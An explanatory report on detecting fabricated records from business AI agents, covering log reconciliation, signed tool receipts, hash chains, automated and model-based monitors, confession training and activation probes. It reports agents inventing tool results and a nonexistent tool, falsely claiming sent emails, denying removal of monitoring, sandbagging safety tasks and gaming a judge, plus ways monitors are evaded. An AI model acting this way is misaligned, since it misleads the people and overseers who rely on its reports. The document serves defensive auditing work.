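The comparison did not wrongly flag any of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented or changed text, though with a sample of this size the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. The comparison also correctly found content missing from 15 of these records. SWE-agent, a widely used runtime, had rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

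People and models that read the records without the independent log did much worse. In an earlier set of runs, one of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Checking records against an independent log therefore seems to help far more than reading them more carefully.

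The number of false alarms depended heavily on the comparison rules. In another test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the runtime never sends the last tool result of a session back to the model, so that result was missing from the log of messages. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained. A company that sets up its own comparison should expect to make similar adjustments.

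The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether a sentence appeared in the outside log, not how often. In a business, an agent could similarly report one logged refund twice. The researchers fixed the problem by letting each log entry support only one item in the record.

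All of these tasks were programming jobs lasting at most seven minutes, and a script made the alterations. The rates could differ for long business sessions in which agents made up the false entries themselves.

### Signed receipts

The reconciler works after a session has ended. A receipt allows software to check a claim before anyone reads it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the runtime issue a receipt for every tool call, with these fields:

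- a unique number and the name of the tool
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output
- the number of results
- key facts from the output, such as names or prices
- the time of the call and how long it took
- a signature

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 32 bytes long, and changing a single character of the data produces a different hash. The signature is also a hash, but the runtime computes it from the receipt together with a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it cannot make a valid receipt for a call that never ran.

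The check has six stages. Here a clerk at the wholesaler asks the agent about a customer's invoices:

1. The clerk asks how many unpaid invoices the garage has.
2. The runtime runs the search, which returns three invoices, and signs a receipt.
3. The runtime gives the model the question, the search result and the receipt's number, but not the key.
4. The model writes an answer and labels each claim with its source, such as a tool result or an inference, and with a receipt number.
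5. A verification program looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
6. The clerk receives the answer with a trust rating.

If the model says there are five unpaid invoices, the program finds the error at the fifth stage because the receipt shows three. If the model adds that the garage is short of cash and labels this an inference, the program checks only that the invoices behind the inference exist.

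Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 for each of six types of error.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
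| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. If it did equally well on the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly customer contacts, it would flag nine of the ten invented ones and about 80 genuine ones.

### Problems with the receipts and their results

The detection rates apply to errors that Basu planted, and Basu notes that real ones may be subtler. For example, Basu simulated an invented tool call by inserting a reference to a call number that did not exist. A real agent might give no number, or cite a genuine receipt for a different call.

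The published figures are also inconsistent. With 200 scenarios of each kind, the six rates give an overall detection rate of 87%, but Basu reports 91%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of scenarios (94.2% of 200 is 188.4). Basu may have counted something other than scenarios, but companies should not base plans on these numbers until that is clear.

According to Basu, changing the result count would make the signature invalid, but the printed formula covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from three to five, or alter the key facts, and the signature would still be valid. The hash of the output would expose the change only if the company had kept the output itself. Including the missing fields in the signature would solve the problem.

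A more basic weakness is that the same key both creates and checks the signatures. *Modelstamp* (2026) points out that with this kind of signature, anyone who holds the key can produce valid evidence. If the wholesaler gives the key to its auditor, the auditor can forge receipts too, and neither can prove to a court which of them made a particular receipt. Public-key signatures avoid this because the runtime signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures.

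The wholesaler could still forge receipts with its own private key. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore proposes that the service receiving a call sign the receipt. If the wholesaler's agent sends an email, the email provider would sign the receipt with a key that nobody at the wholesaler has. Signet, a project begun in 2025 that Figuera reviews, already lets tool servers sign their own responses. Figuera acknowledges that most services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and that the method fails if every service colludes with the company running the agent.

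A receipt must also show how the call ended, because an attempted refund can fail. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a program that sits between the runtime and the tools and distinguishes four outcomes: the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, something rejected the call before it ran, or the tool crashed partway through. After a crash, the money may or may not have moved, so the agent has no basis for reporting that the refund succeeded or that it failed. The program also keeps the signing keys away from the tools so that a compromised tool cannot forge receipts.

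### Attaching a receipt to the right claim

An agent can cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. For example, it could cite the receipt for a brake pad lookup to support a statement about brake discs. The claim and the receipt would each look fine on their own.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim to its evidence with a receipt. The receipt identifies the exact words of the claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the sequence of events that led to the answer. A single hash covers all four, so swapping any of them makes the receipt invalid.

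The check detected 1,275 of 1,280 such test swaps (99.6%). The full check caught 99.2% of swaps that moved receipts from one claim to another. Using a citation with a separate log caught only 18% of these, and adding a shared session number to the citation and the log raised this to 23%.

The method assumes that the runtime and the logging software report events accurately. It also does not establish that the passage supports the claim, which has to be checked separately. In one test, a simple rule based on shared words wrongly accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had worded to pass it.

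### Rejecting calls to tools that do not exist

Sometimes an agent calls a tool that does not exist or gives a tool inputs that it does not accept. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that the runtime can make before it runs a call. The runtime keeps a complete list of tools and their inputs. It rejects a call if the tool is not on the list, if an input is unknown or missing, or if a value has the wrong type, such as "lots" for an amount.

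Iyer gave ten models 1,200 prompts designed to provoke bad tool calls and recorded 322 bad calls. The models invented 34 tools when the runtime described the tools in the prompt and read the calls from the model's text, but only three when the model provider's interface enforced the list of available tools. Larger models were not reliably better. When the calls came as plain text, the small version of Llama 3.1 made bad calls on 55% of prompts and the large version on 57%.

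The check rejects all 322 calls by definition, because Iyer used the same list to decide which calls were bad. The result therefore does not measure how well the check works.

A wrong call can also pass. In a separate test, Iyer combined the name of one tool with the inputs of another, and 61 of 400 such calls met all the requirements. In the wholesaler's software, "confirm order" and "cancel order" might both need only an order number, in which case the check would not detect that the agent had picked the wrong one. An invented purchase order number in the usual format would pass too. If the agent only writes that it made a call, the runtime has nothing to reject.

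The check still takes little effort and is worth having, provided that the runtime answers each rejected call with a clear error message. Such messages kept agents' reports honest in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. The log should also mark the call as rejected, so that nobody later mistakes it for a completed action.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An accurate log loses its value if someone can change it unnoticed. A hash chain makes changes visible by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

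h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with the entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

Suppose the wholesaler's log has 10,000 entries and someone changes a refund in entry 6,000 from $1,400 to $400. The stored hash of entry 6,000 no longer matches its content. If the person recalculates that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 6,001, so they would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry to hide the change.

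However, someone with full access can make the chain look valid again by recalculating all 4,001 hashes from entry 6,000 onwards, which takes almost no time. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which uses a hash chain for agents' tool calls, acknowledges that only an outside copy of a hash can reveal such a rewrite. Depositing a hash with an outsider is called anchoring. If the wholesaler emails the latest hash to its accountant every evening, the accountant can later see that the rewritten log ends in a different hash.

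With a Merkle tree, the wholesaler can prove that an entry belongs to the log without showing the rest, including other customers' entries. A program hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For 10,000 entries this takes 14 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes. As proof, the wholesaler supplies the entry and 14 other hashes, one per round, which total 448 bytes. The garage can then recalculate the root and compare it with the anchored one.

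A Merkle tree proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. *Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to agents' actions, cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined the three techniques and tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions.

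| Tampering | Detected by hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so only an anchored hash shows which came first.

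The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The researchers anchored the hashes on a public blockchain and estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on an inexpensive network. At 10,000 events a month, the wholesaler would need about 5 megabytes of storage and pay 23 cents each month. The wholesaler probably doesn't need a blockchain, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They recommend public blockchains for disputes between companies that have not agreed on a neutral third party.

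Privacy law may require a company to delete customer data from its log. The *aiAuthZ* design calculates the chain from hashes of the sensitive content, so the company can erase the content and still verify the chain.

### An intact log can still be false

These techniques show whether anyone changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a runtime's record and making the runtime falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the outside log revealed all 28 falsifications.

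A chain also cannot reveal an action that never entered the log. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains three emails and its signatures and hashes are all valid, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last possibility.

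Even an outside log can contain a false result if the result is changed before it is logged. In a further test, Dai and colleagues changed failed test results into passes before the runtime or the model received them, so the log of messages also contained the false results. The log of programs still held the original failure signal, which showed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide.

Comparing the agent's account with the log cannot reveal that a tool returned wrong data. If faulty banking software reports a payment that never arrived, the receipt will be valid and the agent's account will match the log. Only the bank's own records can show that there was no payment.

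Few companies will get an independent log with the software they already use, so most that want one currently have to add it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the runtime wrote the record. This included the three frameworks with logs designed to be append-only.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it also does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

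The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It will now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include recruitment, creditworthiness assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, it will start on August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

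Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Legal 500 does not list taking orders for brake discs or posting the invoices among the high-risk uses, so Article 12 probably would not apply to the wholesaler's agent. If the wholesaler also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would probably need to comply.

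## Checking a record's content with code, a second model and questions to the agent

An execution log can confirm that the wholesaler's agent created an invoice, but the amount or order number may still be false. To find out, someone has to compare the record with the data the agent received. Code can do much of this, and a second model can judge some of the rest. A manager can also ask the agent where a figure came from, though the answer may be invented too.

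### Tracing values to their source

A program extracts values such as amounts, dates and order numbers from the record, then looks for each one in the customer's request and in the results that tools returned to the agent. A value is grounded if the program finds it there or can compute it from other values there.

The comparison has to allow for different formats, since an email may give a delivery date as "March 2" while the order gives it as 2026-03-02. Gurram's checking code converts dates, times and spellings to a common form and accepts simple calculations such as averages. Removing the rule for times lowered the share of runs that passed from 46.8% to 44.1%, the largest change among the 20 rules Gurram varied.

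A match can also be a coincidence. If the agent makes up a quantity of 40 and the garage's street number is also 40, a simple search will find the number and accept the quantity. It is safer to compare the quantity only with fields that contain quantities.

### The Monitor's four stages

Kaynar and colleagues built such checks into the Monitor, the system that reviewed their agents' work. When an agent submits a final answer, the Monitor runs four stages, and only the last one uses a model:

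1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. It does not reject anything yet.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result and checks again on the next turn.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. Only after this stage does the program reject answers whose main values are all missing from the tool results.
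4. **Drift.** A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the arithmetic or look for invented values.

The code has to recompute totals before it rejects a record for values missing from the tool results, because the agent may have added up a correct total itself.

An agent whose answer is rejected is told to correct it and may resubmit once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake can still be accepted. The Monitor also supervises the agent while it works. Once a tool has reported an error, Sonnet reviews every further step and can intervene up to five times, for example to stop the agent from repeating a call that will never succeed. The Monitor adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run, most of them for this supervision.

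### One invoice total

Suppose a clerk asks the wholesaler's agent for the total of an invoice to the garage. The invoice has three lines: 40 brake discs for $1,400, 20 sets of brake pads for $360, and delivery for $45. The correct total is $1,805, but the lookup returns only the lines, so the agent has to add them up.

| Agent's answer | Rows the agent received | What the Monitor does |
|---|---|---|
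| "I have checked the invoice" | All three lines | Finds no value and asks for a restatement |
| $1,805 | All three lines | Does not find the total in the tool result, but calculates the same figure and accepts it |
| $1,850 | All three lines | Calculates $1,805 and rejects the answer |
| $980, the correct total of another invoice | The lines of the other invoice | Calculates $980 too, so only the drift check can reject it |
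| $1,760 | Discs and pads only | Calculates $1,760 too and accepts a wrong answer |

The last answer passes because the program adds up the same incomplete rows as the agent, which is also why the $32,000 revenue total passes in the Carnegie Mellon study.

The grounding stage is also lenient, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool result. If the agent correctly gives $1,400 for the discs but invents a purchase order number, the answer still passes because the $1,400 matches. To catch invented fields, a company has to check every value separately.

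### What the Monitor achieved

The researchers repeated the 2,100 runs with planned tool faults, once with the full Monitor and once without its drift check.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Monitor without drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full Monitor prevented more than a third of the fabrications and raised the number of correct answers. The two Llama models improved most, the smaller from 19% to 39% correct and the larger from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recomputation stage sometimes rejected correct answers because it misread what the task asked for, such as a total converted into another unit.

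Partial data caused more fabrication than any other fault, and its fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the rate did not fall (40.7%). Supervision starts when a tool reports an error, and truncated data comes without one. The Monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs with this fault. Its checks on values would also accept a total calculated from truncated rows, like the $1,760 above.

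### A validator that knows the right answer

The Monitor checks an answer against whatever the agent retrieved. Gurram's validator, which passed few of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs, also checks whether the agent retrieved the right information. The validator has four parts, and a run must pass all of them.

| Part | Requirement | Example for the garage's order |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent ran every required call, in the right order where order matters | It looked up the stock before creating the order |
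| Parameters | The calls that ran had the right inputs | It looked up front brake discs, not rear ones |
| State | The changes that succeeded are exactly the required ones | It created one order and changed nothing else |
| Answer | Every required value is present, and every value is grounded in the correct data | It reported 40 discs for $1,400 |

The validator uses no model and always gives the same verdict on the same run. It would catch an agent that looked up the wrong customer and then reported that customer's balance accurately. A check for grounding alone would accept this answer.

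However, the validator needs the correct calls and results in advance. Gurram had them because the tools were simulations that returned the same data for the same inputs. When Gurram reran 10,396 successful calls from the logs, the simulator reproduced every result except the run dates in weather forecasts.

Even a test's answer key needs checking. Gurram found that the stored list of correct calls contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, often because it named a different product. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the request and excluded tasks where this was impossible, such as those with relative dates like "tomorrow".

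The validator agreed only moderately with three human annotators, who disagreed with it on 18 of 85 runs. The tools' actual data supported the validator in 16 of those runs and didn't clearly support either side in the other two. In eight of the 18 runs, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators had seen a description of each task but not the correct data.

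The wholesaler could use a validator on a few hundred test emails for which it has worked out the correct orders by hand, but not on live orders, because nobody has worked out those answers yet. On live orders, it could still compare some inputs with the customer's email, for example to check that the agent looked up the product the garage named. Gurram suggests this kind of check but has not shown how well it works on natural errors.

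### A runtime monitor that mostly withheld answers

Gurram also tested a separate monitor for live use that doesn't need to know the correct answers. It withholds the agent's answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It uses no model and takes about 7 millionths of a second per run.

In the first results, scored by simple text matching, GPT-4o-mini answered 55.8% of 600 tasks wrongly without the monitor and 32.8% with it. The monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have cut the share of tasks answered wrongly to 37.1%. The monitor's choice of which answers to withhold therefore accounted for about 4 points of the 23-point reduction.

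Even this small advantage disappeared with the more reliable validator. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of the tasks the validator could check. In a comparison run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, but about 130 would have been wrong in a random sample of the same size. Differences between the two runs explain some of the gap, but there was no sign that the monitor withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones. It was also no better than chance on three open models.

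The rule about unsupported numbers was the weak part. Judged by text matching, only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because the program mistook list numbering and parts of dates for values. The monitor also could not detect fabrication when the agent had not run any tool, because it had nothing to compare.

A company should therefore compare any such filter with random selection before relying on it. The Carnegie Mellon Monitor passes a stricter test because it raised the share of correct answers, which withholding answers cannot do.

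### How reliable model judges are

Code cannot easily check a sentence such as "the customer accepted the delay", so companies often ask a second model to judge it. In an early version of the Monitor, Kaynar and colleagues asked a model whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had to judge whether answers were correct without being able to verify them, so the researchers moved most of the work to code.

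Researchers often measure a judge by its agreement with humans, using a statistic called kappa. It corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model check the same 100 customer notes, and each accepts 80. If they chose those 80 at random, they would agree on about 68 notes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

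Gurram tested 17 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, against the majority verdict of the three annotators on 100 runs. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Rewording the prompt shifted a single model's kappa by between 0.23 and 0.39, so a company that edits a judge's prompt should test the judge again. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is right, since the annotators themselves accepted invented results.

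Weak model judges can miss a serious problem. When Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, such as the city, the error rate measured by the validator rose by 22.0 percentage points across 1,085 pairs of runs. The rate measured by a panel of three model judges rose by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The panel had already marked 67% of the answers from the unaltered runs as wrong, so it registered few additional failures. The judges also saw only a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which does not show whether a reported temperature came from the right lookup.

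Model judges agree with each other much more often when they have the facts. Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort 216 runs by the agent's behaviour, and the models agreed on 67% of them (a kappa of 0.58). When the same two models compared final answers with the correct ones, they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91).

A company has no list of correct answers for its live records, but it can give the judge the execution log. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated everyday tasks and had a judge compare each agent's reports with the tool results. The judge had to cite evidence for each false or misleading statement and could hold an agent responsible only for information the agent had already received. It voted three times on each run.

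In one of these tasks, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the attachment's original file name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. The email itself was real, but comparing the agent's report with the tool results could expose the deception. The method still depends on the judge, which here was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models under test.

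Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, estimated the cost of using models to rate how harmful an agent's actions are. Each judgment cost $0.044 with two cheap models and $0.89 with three stronger ones, with each model in a group coming from a different company. At those prices, checking the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly customer contacts would cost $88 or $1,780 a month, although the real cost depends on how much text each judgment involves. Apollo recommends mixing models from different companies to widen coverage.

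### Judging an action before it runs

A judge can also check a record before the agent posts it. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model to review each proposed action and send back any that broke a rule, used the wrong tool or contained invented information. The critic had only the information available to the agent at that point. Its training labels came from a group of models that were also given the correct sequence of actions where one was available.

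The researchers tested agents of two sizes in four simulated customer-service settings and measured the share of tasks each agent solved in all four attempts. Adding the critic to an agent already trained on the critic's feedback raised this share in two of the eight combinations of agent size and setting, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. For the larger agent, it rose from 11.1% to 27.8% in the telecom setting but fell from 30% to 25% in telehealth. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the telecom and telehealth tests had only 18 and 20 tasks. Still, a wholesaler that adds a critic should measure whether it helps, because a critic can lead an agent to abandon a correct action.

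### Oversight agents that saw too little

A judge needs the relevant part of the log, which may be expensive for a business to supply. Andon Labs ran oversight agents alongside the agents that managed its vending machines, to look for obvious misconduct and report it as it happened. To save money, the company showed the oversight agents short windows of messages, which overlapped so that a window would not cut an important exchange in half.

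This worked for harmful content that anyone could recognise from the message itself. But Andon Labs found that the oversight agents often could not tell whether a statement was true. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes "As agreed on Monday, we will deliver on Thursday", and the oversight agent sees only Wednesday's messages. The sentence looks normal even if nobody agreed to anything on Monday.

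Andon Labs therefore also exported the full history from time to time and gave it to a reasoning model in much larger pieces. This helps the model check statements about earlier events, but the company learns about fabrications later. An alternative would be to extract each factual claim and search the whole log for its source, so that the judge receives a few relevant entries instead of a window of recent ones.

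### Asking the agent

A manager who doubts an entry will probably ask the agent about it. In one Andon Labs case, an employee asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it ordered goods from Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in, filled the shopping cart and stopped before payment, but it had no such tool.

The employee pointed this out and asked whether the agent was lying. The agent replied that the script ran on a separate server, so it did not appear in the visible list of tools. When asked for details, it gave a name, five inputs, an example and a list of outputs, including a checkout link that would expire after 15 minutes. The employee then mentioned a possible shutdown and asked whether the agent was completely sure. The agent offered to stop preparing carts but never admitted that the tool did not exist.

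People tend to treat detail as a sign of truth because a human who invented a tool on the spot would struggle to write a full specification for it. A language model can write that specification as easily as any other text. The employee's questions only made the agent's story more elaborate, whereas the runtime's list of tools would have shown immediately whether the tool existed. If the wholesaler's agent says that Dana confirmed a delivery by email, the clerk should ask for the message number and look it up in the mail system rather than ask whether the agent is sure.

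Newer models can also give false answers to direct questions. Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsely denied removing monitoring from a program.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals a fabrication that its answers don't. Andon Labs asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, who set its prices. The agent described a pricing team. When someone asked for names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none, then made up four. The agent that falsely reported emailing an inspection report wrote in its reasoning, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

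This source of evidence has become less dependable. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blog thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who saw the model report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes documentation in which OpenAI rates the newer GPT-6.2 models as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

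### Training models to confess

Developers can train a model to answer such questions more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and names anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a false claim does not lower the reward for the main answer.

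*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to confess honestly should work even with an imperfect judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. Training on the main answer then favors the trick. Lying about the trick in the confession would also succeed half the time, but an honest admission is easy to support because the model can point to exactly what it did. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than lying about it.

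OpenAI found some support for this. It trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts in its main answers. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its failures on this task.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. This is a percentage of all runs, so the share of misbehaviour it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of runs, it would have hidden 22% of those cases, compared with about 9% if it had broken them in half of the runs.

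Most of the missed cases came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. That is reassuring about deception, but business records can still be wrong. An agent that adds up half the rows of a table, thinking it has included them all, does not know it has an error to report.

Barak and colleagues found that confession training generally made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour outright instead of saying it was unsure, but results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason. They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. A company using confessions to check its records would therefore need to ask specific questions, such as which tool result each amount came from.

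Confession training changes the same model that does the work, so it could in theory affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into a separate add-on, which is switched off while the model produces its main answer.

### Honesty can change when a model is retrained

A company that has tested one version of a model cannot assume the next version will report failures in the same way. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had already learned to report failures. They trained this same model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure.

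The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. They presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of their failures, depending on the version. Among 19 versions of a larger model with 7 billion parameters, this share ranged from 2% to 59%.

Small rounding differences were enough to cause such changes. The researchers kept the data and random seed the same and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding. The share of admitted failures still ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% across six versions. A penalty for moving too far from the original model on failed attempts made the versions more alike, but the smaller model did worse on the puzzles.

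The experiment used models far smaller than those most businesses use, and tested them on a number puzzle rather than a ledger. But it shows that a model's honesty can change a lot while its accuracy stays about the same. When a supplier updates its model, the wholesaler should therefore repeat its tests for fabrication, even if the new version is just as accurate.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

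While a language model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model's output is wrong or deceptive, without relying on what the agent writes about itself.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls by 18 open models, using 750 tasks per model. The errors included plausible but wrong values of the right type, such as a wrong quantity, that would pass a runtime's ordinary checks. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

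Among models that got more than 80% of their calls right, most probes scored above 0.80, and probes on the largest models scored about 0.06 higher than those on smaller ones. Many probes also scored above 0.75 on kinds of error missing from their training data, which matters because a company cannot predict every mistake its agent will make. However, the tasks were short and clearly defined, unlike a long exchange with a customer.

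An AUROC of 0.80 is far too low for rejecting records automatically, and you can't tell the number of false alarms from even a high score. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a better-performing deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B and gives it an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the probe would catch 17 of the 20 invented entries in the wholesaler's ledger and flag about 100 genuine ones. However, the rates come from the probe's original test, and earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review found that such detectors perform differently depending on the setting and the type of lie.

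A simpler signal than a probe may work as well or better. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that measures of a model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. A probe, however, can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. Pushing the model's activations in the direction the probe had identified did not make its answers factual in any of the seven models.

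Probes also require access to a model's activations, which a company normally has only if it runs an open model itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this by replaying agents' transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and training probes on that model's activations. Such a probe can detect signs of deception in the transcript, but not signs that were present only in the original agent's activations.

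## Matching transactions against bank, supplier and stock records

The checks described so far use the company's own records, such as the agent's log and the data the agent received. To find out whether a sale took place, a company needs a counterparty record, which is someone else's record of the same event, such as the bank's or the customer's. It can also check the goods themselves. In reconciliation, accountants match two sets of records and list whatever appears in only one of them.

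Suppose that on March 30 the wholesaler's agent records a sale of 40 brake discs to the garage for $1,400. The garage never ordered them, and they are still on the wholesaler's shelf.

### Why the books still balance

Double-entry bookkeeping catches an entry whose two sides differ, for example if someone debits $1,400 and credits only $140. The invented sale causes no such difference:

| Part of the books | Change |
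|---|---|
| Accounts receivable (money customers owe) | +$1,400 |
| Stock | −$880 |
| Total assets | +$520 |
| Sales | +$1,400 |
| Cost of goods sold | +$880 |
| Profit | +$520 |

Assets and profit both rise by $520, so the balance sheet still balances. Total debits and total credits each rise by $2,280.

The agent might record more or less than this. If it posts the invoice without a delivery note, the stock figure stays correct and profit rises by the full $1,400. If it also posts a $1,400 payment from the garage, the sale looks settled and nobody sends a reminder. These versions leave different traces outside the ledger, so no single check finds all of them.

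### Bank reconciliation

In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper compares the ledger's bank account with the bank's statement, line by line. Suppose the agent did post the garage's payment, dated March 31. The reconciliation for that day might look like this:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance in the ledger | $52,300 |
| Customer payment that reached the bank on April 1 | −$600 |
| Supplier payment that left the bank on April 2 | +$950 |
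| Bank fee not yet in the ledger | −$25 |
| The garage's invented payment | −$1,400 |
| Balance on the bank statement | $51,225 |

On March 31, the genuine $600 and the invented $1,400 look the same, because both are in the ledger and neither is on the statement. A few days later, only the $600 has reached the bank. The wholesaler should therefore sort unmatched receipts by age and investigate any that have stayed unmatched for longer than a payment normally takes to clear.

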